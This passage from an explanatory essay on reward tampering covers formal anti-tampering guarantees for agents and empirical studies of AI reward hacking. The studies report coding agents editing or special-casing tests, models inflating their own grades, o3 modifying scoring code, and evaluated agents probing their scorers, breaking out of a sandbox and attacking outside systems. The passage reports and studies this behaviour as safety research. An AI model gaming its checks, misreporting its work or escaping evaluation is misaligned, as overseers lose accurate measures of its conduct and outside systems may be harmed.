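In the second experiment, described in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The search could connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

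Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. The scoring rule rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise, because a random network of transistors is very unlikely to oscillate and the search needed something else to reward at first. These circuits appear to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and the signals were stable enough during each 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

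In earlier experiments by Layzell, circuits used the oscilloscope measuring them as an electrical path to 0 volts, and stopped working without it. Some of the evolved oscillators failed when someone disconnected a nearby soldering iron from the mains, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. A simulation didn't oscillate even though it included all the stray capacitance the experimenters expected in the physical circuit.

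Neither experiment involved an agent with a reward program. Thompson also deliberately left out the clock and other restrictions that make a digital circuit's behaviour predictable. Ordinary programs run on circuits that have these restrictions, so they have much less opportunity to exploit such effects. The experiments show that a search can find and use undeclared connections, but they don't show that any particular agent's planning would alter its reward.

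### Accidents and selected exploits

A defender of the incentive proofs could accept all of this and reply that a planner compares actions by their predicted consequences. If its model has no path from its own computation to its reward, no plan scores higher because of the computation needed to find it, so any disturbance that computation causes is accidental. Orseau and Ring note that AIXI and the Gödel machine, as currently defined, can neither predict nor control effects on the device that computes them, which supports this reply for those idealised agents.

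Whether the proof holds therefore depends on whether its diagram describes the real world or the agent's model of it. Everitt and colleagues use diagrams to represent real causal relationships, so if the path really exists, their privacy assumption is false. With BoMAI, the worry was that a mistaken world-model could make an agent misbehave even if the real diagram looked safe. The defender argues the reverse, that a planner need not misbehave when the real diagram is unsafe if its model leaves out the path.

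A planner would find it hard to model the path exactly because, as Orseau and Ring observe, calculating the consequences of its actions has consequences too, which makes the problem self-referential. But an estimate may be good enough. If predicting the heat from one second of planning takes another tenth of a second, predicting the heat from that takes another hundredth, and so on, the planning and all the predictions together take only about 1.11 seconds.

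A planner might also learn to use the path without recognising it. Suppose a chess program's reward tends to rise in complicated positions because they require long searches, which disturb the memory that stores the reward. Once a plain reward maximiser learns that complicated positions bring more reward, it will steer towards them. A current-reward-function agent would score the predicted positions with its present reward program, so it would not gain from this as long as that program stayed intact.

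The defender's reply does not cover a process that selects on measured results. Thompson's search had no model of power wiring or electromagnetism, but over about 250,000 tests it kept configurations that used such effects because they scored well. If only one configuration in 100,000 benefited from an undeclared path, 250,000 independent random tests would have about a 92% chance of including at least one such configuration. An evolutionary search does not draw independent samples, but it tends to keep and improve whatever scores well.

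An unmodelled accident has no particular tendency to increase the reward, and error-correcting memory or a second run may catch it. A selected exploit persists because it increases the reward, and training can make it more reliable. This can happen without any part of the agent representing the path. Everitt and colleagues concede that an agent may not need advanced causal reasoning to exploit a means to reward, since "competence often precedes comprehension".

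What a training process can select depends on what varies between attempts. Timing and memory access vary little in a network that performs the same sequence of operations for every decision, and more in an agent that chooses how long to search or writes out intermediate reasoning. If a particular way of computing happens to come before a high reward reading, a policy-gradient update can strengthen it, just as it can strengthen an accidental bump into a sensor.

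*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. In some, models learned to break the intended constraints of their training environments in ways their developers had thought impossible. This suggests that the problem is not limited to evolved circuits, though a collection of surprising cases cannot show how common it is.

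Selection also has limits. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when the score recorded only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold, and the later search succeeded with a score that rewarded very small improvements. A blind search is therefore unlikely to find a hardware fault that affects the reward only after a long and exact sequence of memory accesses. A planner that understood the hardware might find it, but its model would then include the path, so the defender's reply would no longer apply.

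### Which promise survives?

The guarantee that an agent cannot influence its reward fails if the agent's computation can itself affect the reward. A designer can remove the most obvious shared resources by giving the reward program its own computer, memory and power supply. But separate equipment does not prove that no path of influence remains, since the soldering iron affected some oscillators despite the filtering.

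The guarantee that an agent has no reason to tamper holds up best. It still applies to a planner that scores plans by its present reward function and whose model includes no effects of its own computation, provided that the planning itself stays intact. However, when the agent and its reward share hardware, greater capability can weaken the guarantee. As long as the delivery robot does not know that its reward program drains the battery, it has no reason to install one that uses less power, but a better model of its own hardware would give it a reason.

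The guarantee that training does not teach an agent to tamper holds only if the error that the hardware adds to a rating does not depend on the query. Decoupled approval still works if a warm sensor adds 2 to every rating. But if the error varies with the query, training can favour whichever queries disturb the reading most. A designer could look for such errors by processing many different queries with the same true rating and comparing the readings, but the test would cover only the conditions under which it was run. Thompson's circuit worked across the 10-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, and began to make errors when the chip was hotter or colder.

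## What breaks when the agent can read or rewrite the code that scores it?

Many agents have permission to open the file containing their scoring program, so they don't need heat or stray current to affect it. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs programs, and the tests that decide whether its work passes are often in the same folder as the work. Read access lets the agent inspect the tests or run them on its own examples, while write access lets it change them. The two permissions threaten different guarantees, and some designs require read access.

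### What an agent gains by reading

In current-reward-function optimisation, the agent must run its present reward function on predicted states, so it needs a form of read access to that function. Everitt and colleagues call an implemented reward function "arbitrarily queryable", because it is a program that takes a string of bits and returns a number. The process that turns the world into those bits is harder to query. An agent can run its reward program on a million imagined camera images, but to learn which image a room would produce, it needs the room or a good model of it.

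Being able to query the scoring program gives such an agent no reason to rewrite it, but makes the program's mistakes easier to find. Suppose 1 in 10,000 possible results earns full marks even though the job is not done. An agent that learns about its reward only by acting has about a 1% chance of finding one in 100 independent attempts. An agent that runs the program on 50,000 randomly chosen predicted results has a better than 99% chance. If it can also read the source code, it may spot the mistake without running the program.

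Everitt and colleagues call exploiting a mistake like this gaming, as distinct from tampering. The agent leaves the reward function and its inputs alone and brings about a state that the function scores wrongly. The anti-tampering guarantee still holds, even though the agent fails at its job. They acknowledge that their designs leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function.

Reading defeats a guarantee that relies on the agent's ignorance. In one example, a child with an unriggable learning process could not steer its career until it read a parent's diary. Decoupled approval trains an agent on ratings of actions it did not necessarily take. It requires that the agent not see the query, meaning the action to be rated, before it acts. Hiding the query may not be enough, because the agent can work it out in advance if it can read the state of the random number generator that will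 pick it.

### What an agent gains by writing

Editing stored scoring code matters if the code is run again afterwards. For a plain reward maximiser it always is, because whatever program is in place at the time computes each new reward. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update to replace its reward function with one that always gives the maximum. An agent can also get write access through an oversight. They cite a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable agent might use it to set the score.

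A designer might try to deter rewriting with a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history and subtracts 1,000 points if the agent has ever replaced the function. Suppose honest work earns 1 point per step in a 100-step episode. After 10 steps, the agent installs a new reward function that gives 5 points per step and has no penalty. It finishes with 10 + 90 × 5 = 460 points instead of 100. Everitt and colleagues point out that the original function's penalty no longer applies once a new function is in place. The penalty would count if the agent scored its plans with its present function, and they note that designers can combine history-based rewards with current-reward-function optimisation.

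The table compares how each kind of access affects the main guarantees. Access covers the stored reward function, learning rule, beliefs and queries, where a design has them.

| Design | If the agent can read | If the agent can write |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | Holds, and needs queries; flaws become easier to exploit | Holds for later versions of the function; the copy in use must stay intact |
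| Uninfluenceable learning | Holds | Fails if the agent values plans by what the stored rule will return later |
| Unriggable but influenceable learning | Can fail if the agent learns what its sources will say | Fails in the same way as uninfluenceable learning |
| Belief-based rewards | Holds; the agent may find beliefs that the reward function misreads | Fails if the agent values plans by what its belief store will contain |
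| Value reinforcement learning | Holds | Fails if an edit changes the stored probabilities of the utility functions |
| Decoupled approval | Fails if the agent can predict the query before it acts | Fails if the agent can swap queries or change its own parameters |
| BoMAI, the agent in the locked room | Holds if the agent reads only what is in the room | Does not rule out tampering inside the room |
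| Pessimistic agent | Holds | Fails if an edit removes the hypothesis that deters it |

Uninfluenceable learning still works when the agent can read its learning rule, because the correct reward function is a fixed fact about the environment. An agent that reads the rule, or a child who reads its parents' diaries, learns that fact sooner but cannot change it. Uninfluenceable learning can fail if the agent can overwrite the stored rule, as in the example of the child who does so, unless the agent judges each predicted future by its present rule.

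BoMAI's reward comes from a person at a keyboard, so the room contains no scoring code to read, but the memory that holds past rewards is vulnerable. Suppose the operator entered 0.4 for one episode, and an edit later changes the stored number to 0.9. If BoMAI recomputes its beliefs from the stored record, that episode is now evidence against the model in which its reward is the number the operator entered, and for the model in which its reward is the number the memory ends up holding. Even an edit that BoMAI had nothing to do with therefore supports the world-model that gives it a reason to influence the outside world.

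### A model that sets its own grade

The following experiments can show whether designers are right to assume that agents cannot reach their scorers, and what agents do when they can. The results cannot disprove the theorems, because none of the language-model agents tested was built to one of the proved designs.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models* studies a very simple form of write access, in which the model chooses the number that becomes its reward. The paper first proves that manipulation is optimal under strong assumptions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. One manipulating action always gives a reward of 1 and is available in every state, while an honest action gives at most r on average, where r is less than 1. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The proof is short:

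1. Manipulating at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is the most any policy can earn.
2. One honest step, followed by the best possible behaviour, is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ).
3. The difference is at least 1 − r, so the honest step always costs the agent something.

If honest work earns a reward of 0.2 per step, the agent gives up at least 0.8 with each honest step, whatever weight it places on future reward. On the rocks and diamonds board, by contrast, tampering took time and increased total reward only in a long enough episode.

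The experiment trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to label film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run had 500 rounds over 100 examples, under one of three conditions. In the control condition, an external score set the reward. In "honest", the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In "selfgrade", the model's own grade was the reward.

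When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of answers right, so a model can inflate its grades and still do the task.

A policy-gradient method like the one in this experiment can produce such results without planning. If the model's recent average is 0.6 and it gives itself 0.9, the update makes both the grade and the answer before it more likely, however bad the answer was. The selfgrade condition did not reward accuracy, so low accuracy there is unsurprising.

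In the honest condition, grades did not set the reward, which helps to separate the reward's effect from ordinary overconfidence. For summaries, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 in this condition and by about 0.92 when they set the reward, so the link to reward accounts for about 0.37 of the gap. Part of the rest may come from the accuracy measure, ROUGE, which compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score for using different words. In arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, grades in the honest condition were barely inflated.

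Taking away control of the reward thus removed much of the inflation in these models. The paper warns that this may not be enough for a model that understands what else its grades affect, a possibility the experiment did not test. If people use the grades to decide whether to deploy the model, it could have a reason to inflate them even when they play no part in training.

### Coding agents and their tests

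With coding agents, researchers can vary read and write access separately. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the model had to write a function that counts certain numbers, and an altered test required the answer 3 where the correct count was 2. They told the models to follow the instructions over the tests, so an honest agent fails every task and any pass counts as cheating.

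Among tasks with a single altered answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of those from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to large software projects. It passed only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, which poses short, self-contained problems.

Zhong and colleagues then compared three levels of access on the SWE-bench tasks. By default, agents could read and edit the tests. With read-only access, agents could no longer gain by editing, because the experimenters restored the original tests before scoring. Some agents still cheated, for example by writing code that recognised the tested cases and treated them differently. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored their performance on those tasks.

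Read-only access to the tests still leaves a risk. Suppose a function should handle 1,000 possible inputs and the tests check 20 of them. An agent that can read the tests can store those 20 answers and get a perfect score with a function that is right on 2% of the inputs. Write protection would not stop this, because the agent has not changed the scorer.

Making test files read-only helps more with some models than others, because models cheat in different ways. In the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, more than 79% of the cheating by Anthropic's Claude models and by Qwen3-Coder involved editing the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating over four methods and used each in more than 14% of cases. Read-only access therefore blocks most of the Claude models' cheating but much less of the OpenAI models'.

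Access alone does not determine whether an agent cheats. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions, but only 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any faulty test. The same change cut o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the corresponding SWE-bench tasks by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. An agent whose only goal was to pass tests would have ignored the offer. These results fit the doubts about whether trained agents simply seek reward, since the same model with the same access behaved very differently when the wording of its instructions changed.

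Protection against writing also leaves other information exposed. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, gave agents the job of improving machine-learning models in a folder that also contained the evaluation program. An agent could raise its score dishonestly by changing the evaluator or by training on test data that it was supposed to leave alone. They ran scripted attacks under four sets of rules, with 120 episodes for each of two language models:

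| Protection | Success in changing the evaluator's score | Success in using the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A clean copy outside the folder computes the score | 0% | 100% |
| The training program cannot read the test data | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Scripts designed to attack show what each protection blocks, but not how often an agent would try. Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents without instructions to cheat. These agents changed the evaluator in half of the episodes and never used the test data. That figure combines two types of agent in equal numbers, so one type may have always done this and the other never. The language models were small, and any edit to the main evaluation file counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. Scoring with a clean copy stopped these edits from affecting the result but increased running time by 25% to 31%.

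A clean copy of the evaluator is a Cartesian boundary built by engineers, and it has to enclose everything that affects the score. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) lists the tests, the tools they run, the files they read and the reports they produce. An agent that can reach any of these can influence its score, and the paper says that agents have already done so through each of them. Locking the tests is of little use if the agent controls the program that reports their results. An influence diagram with a single node called "score" would not show these separate routes.

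An agent can also find the scorer without looking for it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) concerns agents that come across an exploitable part of the scoring system while exploring their workspace for ordinary reasons. A designer who wants to deny read access must therefore keep the scorer away from an agent that has good reasons to look through its files.

Secret tests are also less useful for catching cheating than one might expect. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes programming tasks in which agents could easily store the expected answers or edit the test files. Two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, cheated explicitly. A language model judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases, and tests that the agents had never seen added very little.

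### Scores that are not rewards

Most of these agents were no longer in training, so a higher score brought them no reward. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this point in a footnote to its report on cheating. It interprets such behaviour as evidence that models learned to cheat for reward in training and kept cheating on similar tasks. If that is right, an edited test file is evidence of behaviour that earlier training reinforced, not of an agent trying to raise the objective that a proof assigns to it.

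Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, was an early study of reward tampering by language models during training. A late-2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, links reward hacking in the reinforcement learning of production models to broader misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. If that link is general, a scorer that an agent can exploit in training may affect more than the agent's score, and the designers' assumption about which objective the agent learned would also be in doubt.

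METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes attempts by o3 and other models to modify scoring code or obtain the answers used to check their work. o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks, and in at least 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it did so in every run.

METR suggests that this may be because o3 could see the entire scoring function in RE-Bench. Seeing the function would make it easier to bypass and might also prompt the model to try. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR connected the model to its tools differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of seeing the function. Zhong and colleagues' comparison of visible and hidden tests is better evidence of that effect.

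o3 seemed to understand what people wanted. METR asked it ten times whether one of its cheating plans fitted the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. Instructions had a large effect in ImpossibleBench, but METR's result suggests that a designer cannot rely on them instead of protecting the scorer.

### Agents that go looking for the scorer

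If an agent cannot read its scorer, it may try to find out how the scorer works. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, which ask models to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes broke the rules without being prompted to. Common violations included probing the evaluation software for the solution and attacking systems outside the task, such as the one the model was running on.

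In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt failed and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and concludes that training methods have a large influence. This counts against the simple forecast that tampering will become more frequent as capability grows. It is less reassuring about whether barriers around the scoring code will hold, because a more capable model that tries equally often may succeed more often or leave fewer traces. AISI used a language model to flag violations and treats its rates as lower bounds. Asking the models was not a reliable alternative, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half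 the time.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke out of it and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", and less by a wish to steal answers. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so a list of correct solutions would have been little use to them.

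The incident is more relevant to read access than to write access. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but those tasks were small and the agents had few other places to look. OpenAI's agents could not see their scorer either, and they went outside the evaluation to look for clues that would help them trick the scorer. A designer who relies on secrecy therefore has to protect every source from which an agent could learn how the scorer works, including systems that belong to someone else.

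## Can anything be proved if no part is protected?

Every guarantee so far assumes that something is safe from tampering, such as the current reward function, the learning rule, the agent's beliefs or the walls of a room. If the designer cannot be sure that any of these is safe, no agent can in general work out for itself which of its rewards are genuine, as Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*.

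### Rewards that might all be false

Their model, which the one behind REALab later generalised, is an ordinary Markov decision process with a corruption function added. Every state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. What it sees is

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)),

where C_s is the corruption function in state s. In an honest state, C_s returns its input unchanged. One of their examples is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, C_s returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The model treats bugs, badly chosen reward functions and deliberate tampering alike, since in each case the agent ends up in a state where the reading is wrong.

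Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for its environment would. The agent knows only that its environment belongs to some class. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret it could have across the environments in that class.

Suppose the class allows every true reward function and every corruption function. The theorem is that any agent's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image:

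1. Take any environment μ and an episode of t steps. To build the mirror image, replace each true reward R(s) with 1 − R(s), and adjust the corruption function so that every reading stays the same.
2. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way. If it collects a total true reward of G in μ, it collects t − G in the mirror image.
3. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can get in μ. The highest total in the mirror image is then t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in μ and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image.
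4. These two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of M − m. But M − m is the most regret that any policy could have in μ. The theorem follows if we pick the μ for which M − m is largest.

Suppose the robot spends each of 100 steps in either the kitchen or the shower. Its sensor reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Both readings could be correct, or both could be the opposite of the true values.

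| Policy | True total if the readings are honest | True total if both are reversed | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the shower | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always in the kitchen | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Toss a coin at each step | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The coin-tossing robot ignores its reward, but no policy can beat it in the worst case, because any policy's two totals add up to 100.

That robot also has no reason to tamper, so the theorem does not rule out guarantees against tampering. It does rule out a general guarantee that an agent will learn its job from a reward signal that could be false in any way. Everitt and colleagues add that their results do not apply if designers know exactly how the observed reward relates to the true one, because the designers can then define an uncorrupted reward function. A current-reward-function agent could use that function as long as the function stayed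 intact.

The agent in this theorem still has a lot of protection. It always knows which state it is in, nothing interferes with its policy, and the corruption function never changes. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent's information about its state is corrupt, or if its actions can change the corruption function. Dropping these protections would add environments to the class, so an agent's worst case could not improve.

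### Bringing back something to trust

All the positive results in the paper assume limited corruption, meaning that some states are known to be safe and at most q of the others are corrupt. Either condition can hold trivially, but then it doesn't help the agent.

Limiting how many states have corrupt rewards does not guarantee that an agent will do well, even if it treats observed reward as evidence about the true reward. Suppose an agent can move freely between ten states, whose observed rewards run from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and knows that at most two are corrupt. It visits them all and settles in the one with an observed reward of 1. Suppose also that this state's true reward is 0.1, and that the state with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only those two states are corrupt, and the agent observes the same rewards as it would if none were. It gets 0.9 less true reward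 per step than it could, for as long as it runs.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, with n risky states, a plain reward maximiser and an agent that treats reward as evidence can both have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step. For the second agent, the proof requires only that its prior beliefs eventually lead it to prefer one state over all the others. The agent cannot tell which readings are false, so reasoning more carefully about the same readings does not help.

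One problem is that an ordinary reinforcement learner learns about a state's reward only by visiting that state. If the state is corrupt and the observed reward is too high, the agent has no other evidence to correct it. In decoupled reinforcement learning, as Everitt and colleagues call it, the agent can also learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen how much reward it should get for standing in the shower.

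Suppose the robot knows that at most one of its two rooms is corrupt. The table gives true rewards in the order kitchen, shower.

| Kind of learning | Learned in the kitchen | Learned in the shower | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | kitchen 0 | shower 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | kitchen 0, shower 1 | kitchen 0, shower 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled learning, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean that the information from both rooms was false. The ordinary learner can rule out only (1, 0).

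More generally, Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward function if it can observe each state's reward from a safe state or from more than 2q states. If q is 2 and the agent can observe the shower's reward from five states, at least three of the observations are correct, so a majority vote gives the right answer. The expected learning time is finite, but the proof relies on the agent exploring at random, and its bound is loose. For ten states, four actions and an average of at most three steps between any two states, the bound is about 49 million steps.

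In the first case, the protected part is a place. Everitt and colleagues suggest a laboratory where the designers have made it virtually certain that no corruption occurs. In the second case, corruption must not spread, though no particular place has to be safe. If the robot tapes a false reading over its own sensor, the tape goes wherever the robot goes, so all five sources of information about the shower are corrupt and the majority vote is worthless. The protected part is therefore the sensor, which the assumption requires to be free from any lasting change.

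Whether a real method meets these conditions depends on where its evidence comes from. Everitt and colleagues think careful human evaluations in the laboratory can meet them, and so can stories, which an agent can hear in many places and which can describe any situation. An agent that infers what people want by watching them is a harder case, because it mostly learns about states close to its own. In one of their examples, whenever an agent is in a certain state, it sees the person choose an action that suggests they like that state. The person may really like it, or what the agent sees there may be wrong, and no other state provides evidence either way. If the agent considers a fault less likely than a real preference, it stays there for good, even if the person wants it somewhere else.

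An agent that cannot cross-check its rewards can still limit the damage by choosing at random. A quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those that read at least δ, and stays there. Suppose there are 1,000 states, at most one is corrupt, and high rewards are common enough that about 32 states read at least 0.968. The agent's expected true reward is then at least 0.968 × 31/32, or about 0.94 per step. With n states, the general bound on its average regret is

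1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and four goal tiles gave a true reward of 0.9 each. A Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.01 per step. A quantilising agent with δ = 0.8 averaged 0.77. With only one goal tile, the same agent averaged 0.05, so the method works well only if good options outnumber corrupt ones.

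The bound also holds only if the set of corrupted states does not change after the agent chooses. If something could read the agent's random draw and corrupt the chosen state in time, choosing at random would give no protection.

### Moving the agent into the environment

In all these results, the agent's program is outside the environment. Orseau and Ring move it inside in stages to define intelligence for an agent that the environment computes.

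They start with an external agent. Let h be the history so far, u a utility between 0 and 1, γₜ the weight of time step t, and ρ the probabilities that describe the world. The value of a policy π is

V(π, h) = Σ π(a | h) × Σ ρ(o | h, a) × [γₜ × u(hao) + V(π, hao)],

where the sums run over actions a and observations o. The agent's policy and the world appear as separate factors, which is how the Cartesian boundary looks in algebra.

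Orseau and Ring then remove the boundary step by step:

1. The agent gets limited time and memory, and its program outputs both an action and the program it will use at the next step. The agent can now rewrite itself, but nothing else can rewrite it.
2. The agent's code and memory move into the environment. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines what that program actually is. An outside device with unlimited power still runs the code. Orseau and Ring call this a space-embedded agent.
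3. The environment also runs the code, so the agent gets only as much computation as the world gives it. This is a space-time-embedded agent.

Separate actions and observations are no longer necessary, because the environment can read from and write to the agent's memory directly. If πₜ is everything in the agent's part of the world at time t, the value becomes

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

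where the sum runs over the possible contents πₜ. The best agent is the first program π₁, of at most a chosen length, with the highest value. The limit applies only to the first program, and represents how many bits the programmers are willing to write. After that, the agent can grow or shrink as the world allows.

One example takes place in a grid like the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart", and utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy it. Suppose there are three time steps, each weighted 1/3. With a program that does nothing, the heart has a 50% chance of surviving each step, so the program's value is (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125)/3, or about 0.29. Another program builds a shield, which has a 20% chance of destroying the heart at the first step but protects it completely afterwards. Its value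 is 0.8, so it is the better agent.

The formula no longer has a factor for the agent's policy, only ρ. Once the first program is in place, everything the agent does is part of what the world does. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever writes the first program makes a genuine choice, and point out that the programmers are part of the environment too. The boundary between agent and world may also blur or disappear as soon as the agent starts running. We can treat πₜ as whichever part of the world the utility function evaluates, which can be the whole world.

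### An environment that pays every agent but one

An environment that can read an agent's code can treat two agents differently even if they always take the same actions. For any reinforcement-learning agent π, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that gives π a reward of 0 at every step and gives every other agent 1, even an agent that differs from π only by one useless line of code. So no reinforcement-learning agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run.

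This environment violates the privacy condition in an extreme way. The agent's whole program directly affects its reward, and no choice of action can offset that effect. A designer can still look for the agent that does best on average, but the average depends on the probability ρ assigns to such environments.

An environment could also overwrite the agent. For any initial program, there is an environment that replaces it after one step with a program that sets its own reward to the maximum. Even if the initial program has no reason to tamper, nothing about it can rule out this replacement. Any guarantee about the agent's later behavior therefore has to assume something about ρ.

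That assumption could be a probability of change instead of a perfect barrier. Suppose faults have a one-in-a-million chance of changing the program at each step, independently of one another. The program then has about a 37% chance of being intact after a million steps. If the machine keeps three copies and restores them by majority vote after each step, a vote goes wrong only if at least two copies change in the same step. The chance of that is about 3 in a trillion per step, or 3 in a million over the whole run.

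The machine no longer needs any single copy to be safe, just as the robot did not need any single room to be reliable. But the program that counts the votes has to be intact, and the faults have to be independent. Anyone who can change all three copies at once can defeat the scheme, including an agent with a reason to do so.

### Who holds the utility function?

In Orseau and Ring's final formula, the world can alter every part of the agent, but it cannot alter the utility function u, which is part of the formula that someone uses to compare possible first programs. The winning program need not contain u in any form. For example, an agent might keep its heart intact by reflex, without representing that goal.

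This gives the framework something close to an anti-tampering guarantee, depending on what u takes as input. Suppose designers are choosing between two programs for a delivery robot. One delivers a parcel on half of all steps and keeps an accurate record. The other delivers nothing and writes "delivered" in its record at every step.

| First program | Value if u counts parcels | Value if u reads the robot's record |
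|---|---|---|
| Delivers and keeps an honest record | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Falsifies its record | 0 | 1 |

If u counts parcels, the designers pick the honest program, even though nothing protects the record. The program will tamper only where tampering leads to more deliveries. But this is true almost by definition, because we also judge the result by u. Orseau and Ring do not prove an anti-tampering theorem.

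To use the formula, the designers also need an accurate ρ and a way of comparing programs. Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. The comparison also needs a computer to hold the designers' copy of u. If an intruder can alter that computer, the designers may choose the program that falsifies its record. The boundary is now around the people and machines that select the agent, instead of around the running agent.

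Some theories of embedded agents do not use a utility function. Lewandowski and colleagues measure what an agent can do by the algorithmic complexity of its inputs and outputs, the length of the shortest program that produces them. This measure requires no outside judgment of what is good, but it gives the same score to a robot that delivers parcels and an equally complicated one that falsifies its record.

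### Agents that predict themselves

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) doubt that space-time embedding is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. They study a much smaller change to AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts what it will observe given its actions, and treats the actions as coming from outside the world. Joint AIXI predicts actions and observations together, as one sequence with one explanation, and then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

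Wyeth and Hutter's first result shows that this can go wrong in a very simple world, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 at each step and receives the same number as its reward. They prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the correct sequence of rewards falls towards zero. The model never reliably gives a high probability to the reward copying the action. A second result shows that rescaling the model's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are.

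The first result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter point out that joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence of actions itself, so they do not know whether it would behave well in practice. They prefer an earlier variant, reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can include worlds that contain the agent. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and they are unsure how it would treat self-improvement.

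All of their theorems concern prediction, and none rules out reward tampering. As in the textbook model, the agent receives the reward as part of what it observes.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also describes agents that predict their own actions. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes, which include its own behaviour and everything around it. The paper's main achievement is a set of hypotheses large enough to contain the agents that use it. Several of these agents can therefore learn to predict one another, which copies of AIXI cannot do.

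These agents treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two identical agents play the one-off game described earlier, in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A standard agent defects, because it gets more by defecting whatever the other does. An agent that expects its twin to make the same choice cooperates, because it expects to get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

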